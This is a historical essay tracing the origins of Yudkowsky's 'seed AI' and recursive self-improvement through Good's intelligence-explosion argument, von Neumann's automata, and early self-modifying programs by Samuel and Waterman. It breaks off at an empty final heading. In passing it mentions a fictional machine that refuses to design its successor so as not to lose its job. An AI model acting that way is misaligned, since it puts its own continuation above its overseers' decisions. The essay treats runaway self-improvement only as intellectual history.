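# The sources of seed AI and recursive self-improvement

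## What "seed AI" meant and the claims it contains

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts out weaker than a human mind, understands its own program, and rewrites that program repeatedly until it surpasses people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no formal training in the subject, set out the idea in web pages and mailing-list posts between 1998 and 2002. He described a process now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself further.

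Parts of the seed AI idea were in print before Yudkowsky was born. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. By the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. What Yudkowsky took from such work and what he added differ for each part of the idea, so the parts need to be examined separately.

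In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly", Yudkowsky meant benevolent. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

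### The definition of 1999

Yudkowsky's clearest short definition of seed AI is in *Re: AI*, a message he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in November 1999. He was replying to another member, Rob Harris, who had compared seed AI to the evolution of life and scoffed at the idea that it might become humanity's nemesis. Yudkowsky said that he had invented the term and was not worried about a nemesis either. A seed AI, he wrote, is "an AI that understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, or building things at molecular scale.

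He added that this requires self-awareness, but only in the sense that the program has a model of itself. He was making no claim about conscious experience.

A chess program can illustrate the main technical terms. Its *source code* is the instructions its programmers wrote to make it run. This code will include *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as "look at captures first" that guide a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success. The *architecture* is the overall organisation of the program's parts, for instance one part that generates moves and another that scores positions. Replacing "look at captures first" with "look at checks first" changes a heuristic, while adding a part that models the opponent's habits changes the architecture. A rule such as "drop any heuristic that has not helped in the last thousand games" is a *meta-heuristic*, because it is a heuristic about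 other heuristics.

Yudkowsky cared a great deal about the distinction between an AI's architecture and the rest of it. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he held that an AI that understands its architecture can write new abilities, new architectures or better AIs, while one that doesn't can only "optimize optimizers", making its existing parts run better.

Yudkowsky's later definitions are shorter and drop some of this. In a May 2000 notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In spring 2001, in an announcement to the Foresight Institute about the Singularity Institute's tax status, he described it as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

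### The texts and what survives of them

Seed AI grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier enthusiasm for the "Singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which technology produces minds greater than human and ordinary forecasting fails. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two web pages. *Staring Into The Singularity* tried to convince readers that greater-than-human minds would be incomprehensible, and urged them to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. *Algernon's Law* (1996) was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with current technology. Judging from the announcement, the practical advice at this stage was about human brains.

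Yudkowsky (1998) turned to machines in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he announced on the evening of 7 September 1998. He described it as "a fairly massive tome", about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and offered several alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". He put up a temporary version in time for an online colloquium on Vinge's Singularity, where the commentators included the novelist David Brin, whose contribution survives as Brin (1998). Another commentator, the philosopher Max More, had doubted that human-level AI would immediately become drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky credited More with provoking the whole work. Yudkowsky had tried to write down the properties of a seed AI that were relevant to More's doubt, and at about three in the morning realised that the answer needed its own page.

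The table of contents reads like a construction manual. Yudkowsky listed only the finished sections, which is why the numbering jumps about. After an opening on "Pragmatism and allowable methods" comes "Seed AIs", and then a long run of headings on the parts of a mind:

- "domdules", his word for modules that each handle one domain, and the world-model that integrates them;
- a sequence he abbreviated as RNUI, for representing, noticing, understanding and inventing;
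- symbols and memory, adaptive code, reflexive reasoning, causality and goals.

Most of the manual is about how to make a mind in the first place, with one heading for "Self-enhancement and domino enhancement". It also includes a worked "sample thought", a section on "The AI Advantage", and one on "self-swallowing compilers" (a compiler turns source code into something a machine can run). A section on goals rejects "Asimov Laws", the fixed rules of conduct that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

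About an hour after that announcement, Yudkowsky announced *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a text of about 65 kilobytes that he described as "a few conclusions drawn from" the longer work. Two minutes later he posted long extracts from it under the heading *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). Eleven days after that, the economist Robin Hanson complained that one of Yudkowsky's posts was not a technical analysis. Yudkowsky explained in his reply to Hanson (1998) that the post was a selection from *Singularity Analysis*, which was itself a summary, and that *Coding* was the full speculation, too long to put on a mailing list.

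According to the *Timeline*, he first mentioned *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) to a mailing list in September 1999 and published version 1.0 on New Year's Day 2000. On 18 May 2000 he released a new edition of the manual, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), with the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and version 2.2.0 followed that September. The Institute also issued "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which the AI Alignment Forum's entry on seed AI lists as a reference. The last of the series is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which he announced as a draft in April 2002 and which came out as a book chapter in 2007.

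*Levels of Organization* exists in full as a manuscript, mirror sites hold copies of *Singularity Analysis* and *The Plan to Singularity*, and the mailing-list posts are in public archives. *Coding*, the most important of these texts, is harder to consult. Footnotes in a hostile wiki biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, give addresses for Wayback Machine snapshots of the 1998 and 2000 editions, both captured on 2 February 2001. Without those snapshots, an account has to rely on the announcements, the summary in *Singularity Analysis*, and short passages that readers copied into their messages. One of these passages, in a mailing-list exchange of June 1999, is about David Marr's computer model of human vision. Yudkowsky wrote in his comment on the passage that Marr deserved "major kudos for pre-inventing the concept of domdules". Only the title of "General Intelligence and Seed AI" is known here.

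Yudkowsky has since disowned all of these claims. On his personal website, he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

### Six claims in one picture

The definition and the texts around it run together at least six claims:

1. A machine able to design machines can design better ones.
2. A program can change the rules by which it changes itself.
3. It does so by understanding its own source code.
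4. It can start well below human level.
5. Past some threshold, the gains compound.
6. This is a way to build AI, and not only a forecast about it.

A person can believe some of these and reject the others, and several of Yudkowsky's correspondents did exactly that.

Yudkowsky based his case for machines as designers on an analogy with sight. People have a visual cortex, so they can picture a turning cube without doing any geometry. They have nothing comparable for code, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he compared the human programmer to a blind painter. An AI could have what he called a "codic cortex", a module that perceives code directly. With this module and human-level thought, he argued, the machine would program better than the people who made it. To show how the two would combine, he imagined Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, with the chess computer Deep Blue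 inside his head. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a blink later, have a million moves checked. This is a good argument that such a machine would write code quickly and with few bugs, but a weaker one that it would know which code makes a mind more intelligent, which a designer also needs to know.

A seed AI must be able to change the rules by which it changes, which is a stricter requirement than being able to learn. Many programs learn by adjusting stored numbers according to a fixed rule. Yudkowsky thought the human brain was limited in the same way. Genes specify a process that wires the brain, and the brain then thinks, but its thinking does not improve the wiring process. He wrote that this series of stages "isn't even circular". In a seed AI the process is circular, because the system that makes the improvements is also one of the things being improved.

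None of this requires understanding. Evolution improved animals without it, and in May 2000 one list member, Eugene Leitl, argued that AI should be improved the same way. In a reply about *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which he had not yet read, Leitl (2000) proposed starting with a population of mutation functions, small programs that alter other programs, and letting them operate on one another. Nobody knew how to write a program that modifies machine code without breaking it, so he wanted the machine to find out by trial and selection. In Leitl's scheme the rules for changing programs can themselves change, but no program reads its own source code and understands what the code is for. Every version of Yudkowsky's definition requires a program that does this, and he disagreed over this requirement with people who otherwise agreed with him about self-improvement.

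The word "seed" suggests that the AI starts with little ability. The 1999 post does not say this, but *The Plan to Singularity* describes the seed AI as "initially dumber than human". Yudkowsky gave his fullest reason for the low starting point in *Levels of Organization*. Evolution could not plan ahead, so it produced very complex brains without general intelligence long before it produced general intelligence. Human designers can plan, so they can start with a crude version of the complete system, which Yudkowsky called "a complete but imbecilic mind", and use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest. He warned that even this primitive mind would need a great deal of machinery. The starting point could therefore be low in ability and still very hard to reach.

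In 1998, Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the threshold at which an AI's improvements begin to compound. Below it, each improvement leads to a smaller one until the AI stalls. Above it, each gain in intelligence produces enough further gain to keep the process going. More challenged this part of the argument, granting that human-level AI would come but doubting the leap beyond it. His objection shows that the existence of a clever machine settles little about its later growth. Yudkowsky was also unsure. He guessed that the threshold would be the understanding of architecture, but attached "no great force" to the idea that this would be the last obstacle.

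The remaining claim concerns what to do. Yudkowsky called *The Plan to Singularity* an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. When a reader asked him in June 1999 whether he had started building "this beast", he answered that he was mostly working on getting the hardware and the programmers. The original plan relied on an open-source AI architecture named Aicore, a new programming language named Flare, and a commercial industry that would sell AI as a programmer's assistant. After July 2000 he replaced most of this with a private research team, because he thought his better understanding of seed AI might let a project get by with fewer resources. The Institute started work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in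 2003, by the *Timeline*'s account, so the construction plan was never tested.

### Documented sources and predecessors

Earlier work contains something similar to each of the six claims. A *documented source* is an earlier work that Yudkowsky names or plainly uses in his writing of the period. A *predecessor* is one that states the same idea, whether or not he had heard of it. A work can be both.

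Yudkowsky's debt to Vinge is unusually well documented. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reaching the second paragraph of page 47, where Vinge writes that human history will have reached "a kind of singularity". He recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published *Staring Into The Singularity*, and by his own account "got large chunks of it wrong". The sequence of dates fits his account. The passage explains why Yudkowsky cared about the Singularity, but not where he got the idea of a program that reads and rewrites its own code.

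By contrast, its date and content are enough for Good's 1965 argument to count as a predecessor. It would count as a documented source only if Yudkowsky mentioned it or borrowed something from it too specific to be a coincidence.

The resemblance alone doesn't establish direct influence, because people can reach the same idea independently. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so anyone who imagines a machine that beats us at all intellectual activities can conclude unaided that it would beat us at designing machines. Ideas also reach people through intermediaries, and someone on a mailing list full of people who had read Vinge could easily pick up an argument without reading its original source. Better evidence than general likeness would be an odd detail, such as a peculiar term, an unusual example, or a mistake copied from someone else.

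The absence of a name is poor evidence that Yudkowsky had not read that person's work, particularly for the 1998 texts. A name missing from the announcements and extracts of *Coding* may still appear elsewhere in its 210 kilobytes. These texts were also web pages and emails, where few people bother with references, and Yudkowsky signed many of his with the disclaimer that he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew. *Levels of Organization*, which he wrote for an academic book, has scholarly citations throughout. A name that first appears in 2002 could therefore mean that he had read something new, or only that he was now writing for people who expected a bibliography. This uncertainty does not apply to Eurisko, which he discussed by name in *Singularity Analysis*, called "the best existing example of a seed AI" in *The Plan to Singularity*, and cited again in 2002.

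## Machines that design better machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper more than fifty pages long, argues in one paragraph that a machine able to design machines can design better ones. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

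Good first presented the material at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. He was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

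He wrote in his first sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He suggested that it would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of at least 100,000 million pounds that another writer had put on the economist John Maynard Keynes. He allowed that the value might be negative ("the sign is uncertain"), because the human race might become redundant.

### The machine Good had in mind

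Good's paper has about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and about twenty on groups of brain cells. Most of it is about how a brain, and so perhaps a machine, could physically hold memories and meanings.

Good began from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that fire together for up to half a second, dominating the cortex. Each assembly corresponds to a single element of conscious thought, such as a word. Good added the *subassembly*, a smaller and more tightly connected group. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active for a while, typically about ten seconds. Two assemblies are associated largely because they share subassemblies, so those still active from one thought help to trigger the next.

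On this theory, what a statement means to a listener is its tendency to change which thoughts come next, and the physical form of the meaning is the set of subassemblies still running after he has heard it. Good proposed a measure of this. Let S be the statement, T the thoughts the listener has just had, G his frame of mind, and A some assembly that might fire next. The quantity is

log [ P(A | T, G, S) / P(A | T, G, not S) ],

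the logarithm of how much likelier A becomes if someone tells him S than if someone tells him that S is false. The values for every A, T and G together make up, as a first approximation, the meaning of S. Good thought that brains store meanings to save room. If people could word each proposition in a hundred ways and the brain stored every wording separately, a single link between two propositions would take 10,000 links between wordings.

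Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be an enormous artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, and an ordinary computer to help it. A teacher would train it with reward and punishment, much like a child. Good didn't say how it would then improve on its own design. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

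### From a better designer to an explosion

A book extract on Gizmodo describes Good's paragraph as "a simple and elegant proof". It is a good argument, but two of its steps need more support than he gave.

The definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines than any human can. But Good's argument requires it to design a machine better than *itself*, which doesn't follow from the definition alone. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the first machine, it can be no better than the best machine humans can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

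Good's argument still has a weak spot, because he compares his machine with "any man", one person at a time. The first ultraintelligent machine would presumably be the work of a great many people over decades, each building on the others' results. A machine could outdo each of them and still be unable to do alone what they had done together. Running many copies of it would probably solve the problem, but how many copies anyone can run depends on hardware and money, not on how intelligence is defined.

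The step from "better" to "explosion" is a bigger problem. Chalmers saw that it requires what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

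Chalmers thought that the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. His evidence was that small differences between people produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing was a somewhat better designer than the average person, yet he could design a computer and the average person could design nothing comparable. This is suggestive, but Turing was working in a field where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. His example is weak evidence about the tenth generation of machines, which would start with the problems that the previous nine had been unable to solve.

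David Thorstad (2024), another philosopher, pressed this point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He pointed to evidence that good ideas get harder to find. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips came to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that bottlenecks limit growth, because a project can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Instant design work is of limited help if the designer must then wait months for a factory. Physical resources also run out. And on many tasks, huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance, so intelligence need not grow explosively even if hardware does.

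These are serious objections, though the chip figures are less damaging than they look. They come from a period when the number of researchers rose while their native ability stayed roughly the same. In Good's process the researcher also improves, so the outcome depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty. Economic history offers little evidence about that, because no generation of engineers has been able to redesign the brains of the next. Bottlenecks would slow the process but not prevent it, and they matter less for improving a program than for improving a chip.

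Some of the disagreement is also about what "explosion" means. Thorstad argues against the idea that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower standard, explaining in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A few generations of improvement, followed by a plateau well above human level, could meet that standard if the machines were fast and numerous.

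Good himself wondered, in another note to the 1962 essay, whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large. He preferred more ordinary explanations of why people aren't cleverer. Perhaps neurons can't shrink further without too much noise, and perhaps heads can't grow further without making people top-heavy. Neither limit would apply to a machine. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling around the level of gifted humans. In both 1962 and 1965 he had no doubts about what would happen after they passed that level, though the evidence he offered didn't justify that certainty.

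### Good's earlier versions

The 1965 paragraph was at least the third time Good had made the argument in print. He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he supposed that people had built a good enough machine at a cost of, say, $100 million. They could then have it design an even better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. The outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

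Good had therefore described the essential step, from a good machine designing a better one to an explosion, six years before his famous 1965 paper, though without the definition or the term "ultraintelligent". He also made an argument about speed that he left out of the 1965 paper. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". In that case, there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess for a really useful artificial brain was twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years.

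Earlier in the lecture, Good came close to another idea in seed AI, that a program can change the rules by which it changes itself. He defined learning as using experience to modify a procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which he called type II. "Learning of type II" means using experience to improve that method, "and so on". He guessed that successive layers of the human cortex might correspond to higher types of learning.

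Good also saw a practical difficulty. A machine that could detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so sometimes improve without any outside response. But it would need a way to tell that the new classification was better. Good could give a criterion for simple cases, such as points that fall into clusters. For anything more general, he thought the machine would need a measure of simplicity, and he had none to offer. He also never connected type II learning, in which a machine learns how to learn, with the explosion, in which machines design their successors. He reached the explosion eight pages later in the lecture, by a different argument.

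In the 1962 essay, Good added the machine's knowledge of itself to the argument. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. From there, many times the expense would probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. Then, he wrote, we could "educate it and teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a far larger and more economical machine.

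That clause is the closest Good came to Yudkowsky's definition, because it requires the machine to understand how it works before it can design something better. But the machine gets this understanding from a lesson its teachers give, and Good doesn't say what the lesson would contain. This omission is especially awkward for the neural network he described in 1965, since the people who trained it would not necessarily know how it stored what it had learned.

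In both 1962 and 1965 he cited his 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, so he himself dated some form of the idea to that year.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Another line of thought concerned machines that reproduce. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could make another at least as complicated as itself. This runs against common sense, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes.

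Von Neumann's scheme has three parts. Machine A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Machine B copies instructions. A controller, C, has A build the object and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new object and releases it. When the instructions describe A, B and C, the combined machine builds a duplicate that contains a copy of those instructions and can do the same again. If the instructions also describe another device, F, each duplicate will make an F too. An accidental change in the part that describes F then passes to the offspring, which still reproduce but make a slightly different F. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation.

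In lectures given at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann concluded that automata with more than some minimum number of parts can make others as complicated as themselves or more so, while those with fewer can make only simpler ones. He used "complication" to mean how involved a thing's purposive operations are, or its "potentiality to do things". He had no good estimate of the minimum but thought it was in the millions.

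In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, lukeprog (2012) judged that von Neumann came "very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He quoted von Neumann's 1949 lectures, which said that above a "critical size" the synthesis of automata, if properly arranged, "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and of higher potential than itself. This process closely resembles Good's chain of machines.

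But von Neumann's automata do not design anything. In the 1948 lecture he said explicitly that for a machine to build something more complex than itself, someone must give it correspondingly larger instructions. He had in mind variation of the kind found in living things as the source of new designs. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interprets the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution through inherited variation, not for mere copying, which even crystals can do. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he regarded self-reproduction and evolution as ways to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. Good replaced the mutations with an intelligent designer, and the speed of his explosion depends on that replacement. In his 1959 lecture, Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" compared with intelligent control.

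There is little evidence that Good got the idea from von Neumann, though both wrote of a "critical size" and of an explosion. The Illinois lectures were not published until 1966, and when Good cited von Neumann in 1959, it was for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components. After Hiroshima, anyone might have described a chain of events in the language of a nuclear chain reaction. Another possible source is Turing, whom Good cited at the start of his 1962 essay. In a 1951 passage that lukeprog quotes, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". But he expected this to happen through machines learning, and in that passage he did not mention machines that design machines.

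### Good's machine beside the seed AI

Good's machine is already above human level when it starts designing. His lizard and his baby resemble the "initially dumber than human" AI in *The Plan to Singularity*, but human engineers build the lizard-level machine and then spend more money to reach the next level. The machine contributes nothing to its own design until it has passed Newton. A seed AI helps with its own design from early on, while it is still worse than its programmers at most things. Good's argument doesn't support that idea, because it depends entirely on the premise that the machine is a better designer than the people who made it.

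Chalmers noticed that the process could also start with a system well below human level, if that system could improve itself or design better systems and its successors could do the same. That is true, but the condition needs a lot of justification. Someone who starts above human level can argue that the machine must be able to design a better one, because humans were able to design it. Below human level this argument isn't available, and the only way to show that a machine can improve itself is to describe how it would do so.

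The two men also differed over what changes when machines improve. For Good, one machine normally designs another. He considered self-improvement only to answer an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He had made the same reply in 1962 and suggested that the machine might improve itself by becoming larger. Both replies involve adding hardware. Good never describes a program that reads and rewrites its own instructions, and the neural network he expected would hardly have had instructions in a readable form.

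### How the argument reached Yudkowsky

Vinge was an obvious route for Good's argument. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his argument that it could design better machines, set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need to make. After an ellipsis, Vinge added a sentence from Good's conclusions, some forty-five pages later, saying that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits.

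Given Yudkowsky's devotion to Vinge's idea of the Singularity, it would be surprising if he hadn't read the essay by the time he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* in September 1998. If he had, he had seen Good's argument there, but only in its barest form. Vinge's quotation omits the machine that improves itself by acquiring equipment, the neural network, the 1962 lesson in which people teach the machine its own construction, and the references to Good's earlier pieces. So Yudkowsky could have got the idea of machines that design better machines from the quotation, but nothing of what Good wrote about self-understanding.

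The full paper was harder to come by. One web copy, made by Robert J. Bradbury, carries a creation date of 13 September 1999, a year after Yudkowsky announced *Coding*. By then, Yudkowsky could also have picked up the argument in conversation. The Extropians mailing list, an important forum for such ideas, had been running since 1991. According to lukeprog, its early discussions were private by agreement among the subscribers, so an early exchange about Good there might have left no public trace.

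Yudkowsky later credited Good openly, writing on his personal website that the "famous statistician" coined the term "intelligence explosion". But he explains the term as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself and so become smarter still, which means he is reading his own idea of seed AI back into Good's argument. He wrote the page after 2002, when he had already disowned his early work, so it shows that he came to regard Good as a forerunner but not what he had read in 1998.

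Years later, Yudkowsky returned to Good's 1965 paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper opens with Good's definition under a heading about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky calls this an open problem, whereas Good had used the word "unquestionably" for the same step.

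## Programs that improved their own rules, 1950 to 1997

While Good was imagining machines that would design their successors, other researchers were writing programs that changed themselves in smaller ways. Some could adjust only a few numbers, while others could revise their rules, their instructions or, much later, their method of learning. In the early decades, programs that could change more of themselves did not necessarily improve more, and the one that could change the most did worse than random guessing.

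### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be easier than writing one that simulates an adult mind. Yampolskiy (2015) begins his history of the subject with this passage in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

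Turing argued that a machine can learn even though its rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do, because learning changes only the less important rules. He compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while ordinary laws change. Most self-improving programs have had a similar permanent part, which improves the rest of the program but is never improved itself. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky later called this "non-recursive optimization".

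Yampolskiy also writes that Good, Minsky and von Neumann "echoed" Turing's approach, but this blurs an important difference, because Turing's machine never redesigns itself. A teacher trains it, and if it learns poorly, the experimenter designs another. Turing preceded Yudkowsky in proposing to start with a mind of low ability, but he hoped it would need very little mechanism, whereas Yudkowsky warned that even an "imbecilic" mind would need a lot.

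### Changing the numbers

Arthur Samuel of IBM spent years of his spare time programming computers to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of play.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked backwards to choose a move, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum,

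score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

in which each f measures one side's advantage in some feature of the position, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is the weight of that feature. Learning meant finding better weights.

To do this, the program needed a way to tell that its weights were wrong, but Samuel saw that its only measure of a position was the formula he was trying to improve. He solved this problem by using the look-ahead. A score worked back from several moves ahead is usually more accurate than one computed directly from the current board, even when the same formula produces both. The program compared the two scores and used the difference, which Samuel called delta, to detect errors in its weights.

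Suppose there are only two features, both with a weight of 4. The machine is 3 points ahead on mobility and 2 behind on control of the centre, so the direct score is 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 4. Looking ahead gives 10, so Delta is +6 and the formula underrated the position. The weight on mobility should rise because mobility pushed the score up, and the weight on the centre should fall because it pulled the score down. With weights of 5 and 3, the direct score becomes 9, much closer to 10.

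Samuel's program set its weights indirectly. It kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta, and used these correlations to set the weights in powers of two. A feature with a correlation of 0.6 would get four times the weight of one with 0.25, because the rule rounded their ratio of 2.4 down to 2 and made the weight ratio 2². Early versions compared new scores with scores saved under the old weights, and this shifting standard made the weights oscillate.

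The program could also replace features. Samuel had written 38 of them, and the program used 16 at a time. After each move it gave the weakest a mark. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place. Samuel replied to the objection that the program ought to generate its own features by saying that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it.

In a separate experiment with plain memorisation, Samuel came close to making gains compound. The program stored positions it had met, with scores from looking, say, three moves ahead. When a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, so it was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store that result and build on it again. But after some 53,000 stored positions, it was still only "a rather better-than-average novice". It had become good at openings and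 recognised many winning and losing endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. The gains did build on one another, but the number of possible positions grew much faster, and Samuel estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least twenty times as many stored positions.

Samuel kept control of the program's goal and the form of its formula. He fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, because if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers better and better. The formula was a weighted sum, which treats its features as independent, though they rarely are. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel therefore introduced tables that score combinations of features. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was a change to the architecture, made by Samuel rather than by the program, which had optimised its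 parts. The program became much stronger but still couldn't outplay masters.

LessWrong's entry on seed AI mentions Samuel as an early figure in machine learning and says that such methods never gave a program the ability to understand its own programming. That is a fair judgement of his checkers player, which was a predecessor of seed AI only in the broad sense that it improved through its own activity. The entry was written years later, so it is not evidence that Yudkowsky drew on Samuel's work.

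### Changing the rules

A rule of thumb is harder to revise than a weight, because the program first has to find it. In his Stanford dissertation, *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, Waterman (1968) pointed out that the heuristics in existing programs were so mixed up with the rest of the code that even a close reader could hardly identify them. He moved them into a list of "production rules". Each rule links a type of situation to an action, and the program applies the first rule in the list that fits. Separate entries define the terms that the rules use.

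Waterman tested this on betting in draw poker. An invented hand, simplified from one of his abstract examples, shows how a correction works. Suppose the list includes the rule "if the pot is large, call", and a definition of a strong hand as one worth more than 20 points. The program has a hand worth 15 and the pot is large, so it calls. A human trainer then supplies three pieces of information:

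- the right decision, which was to bet high;
- the facts that mattered, which were the hand and the pot;
- the reason, which is that this hand should count as strong and this pot as large.

The program lowers its cutoff for a strong hand so that 15 qualifies. It then writes a new rule, "if the hand is strong and the pot is large, bet high", and inserts it just above the rule that went wrong. If the new rule came lower down, the program would never reach it in this situation.

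Adding a rule after every mistake would soon have made the list unmanageable, so the program first looked for an existing rule of the same form that recommended the right action, and widened its conditions to cover the new case. Waterman reported that the program needed few rules and few training trials to build an effective set of poker heuristics. It could also learn during ordinary play, using a set of logical statements about poker instead of the trainer.

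Waterman had to change the definition of a heuristic. The usual definitions required a heuristic to reduce the effort of searching. But a program that generates its own heuristics will generate some useless ones, and it needs to be able to rate a heuristic as bad. Waterman therefore made saved effort one measure of a heuristic's quality instead of part of the definition.

Deciding which heuristic to blame for a loss was the harder problem, because it meant finding the bad decisions and then the heuristics behind them. During training, the trainer identified the bad decisions by judging each bet separately. Finding the heuristic responsible was then fairly easy, because the rules were in an ordered list and exactly one of them determined each bet. The program changed that rule, or the rules around it, only after a bad decision. This method wouldn't work as well in a program where dozens of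 heuristics each contribute a little to a decision.

Waterman's program is a much closer predecessor of seed AI than Samuel's, because it could write new rules and change what their terms meant. But its meta-heuristics, the instructions for repairing rules, were ordinary code outside the rule list, and the program could not revise them. Lenat later removed this separation in Eurisko, where heuristics could apply to other heuristics and to themselves.

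### Changing the program text

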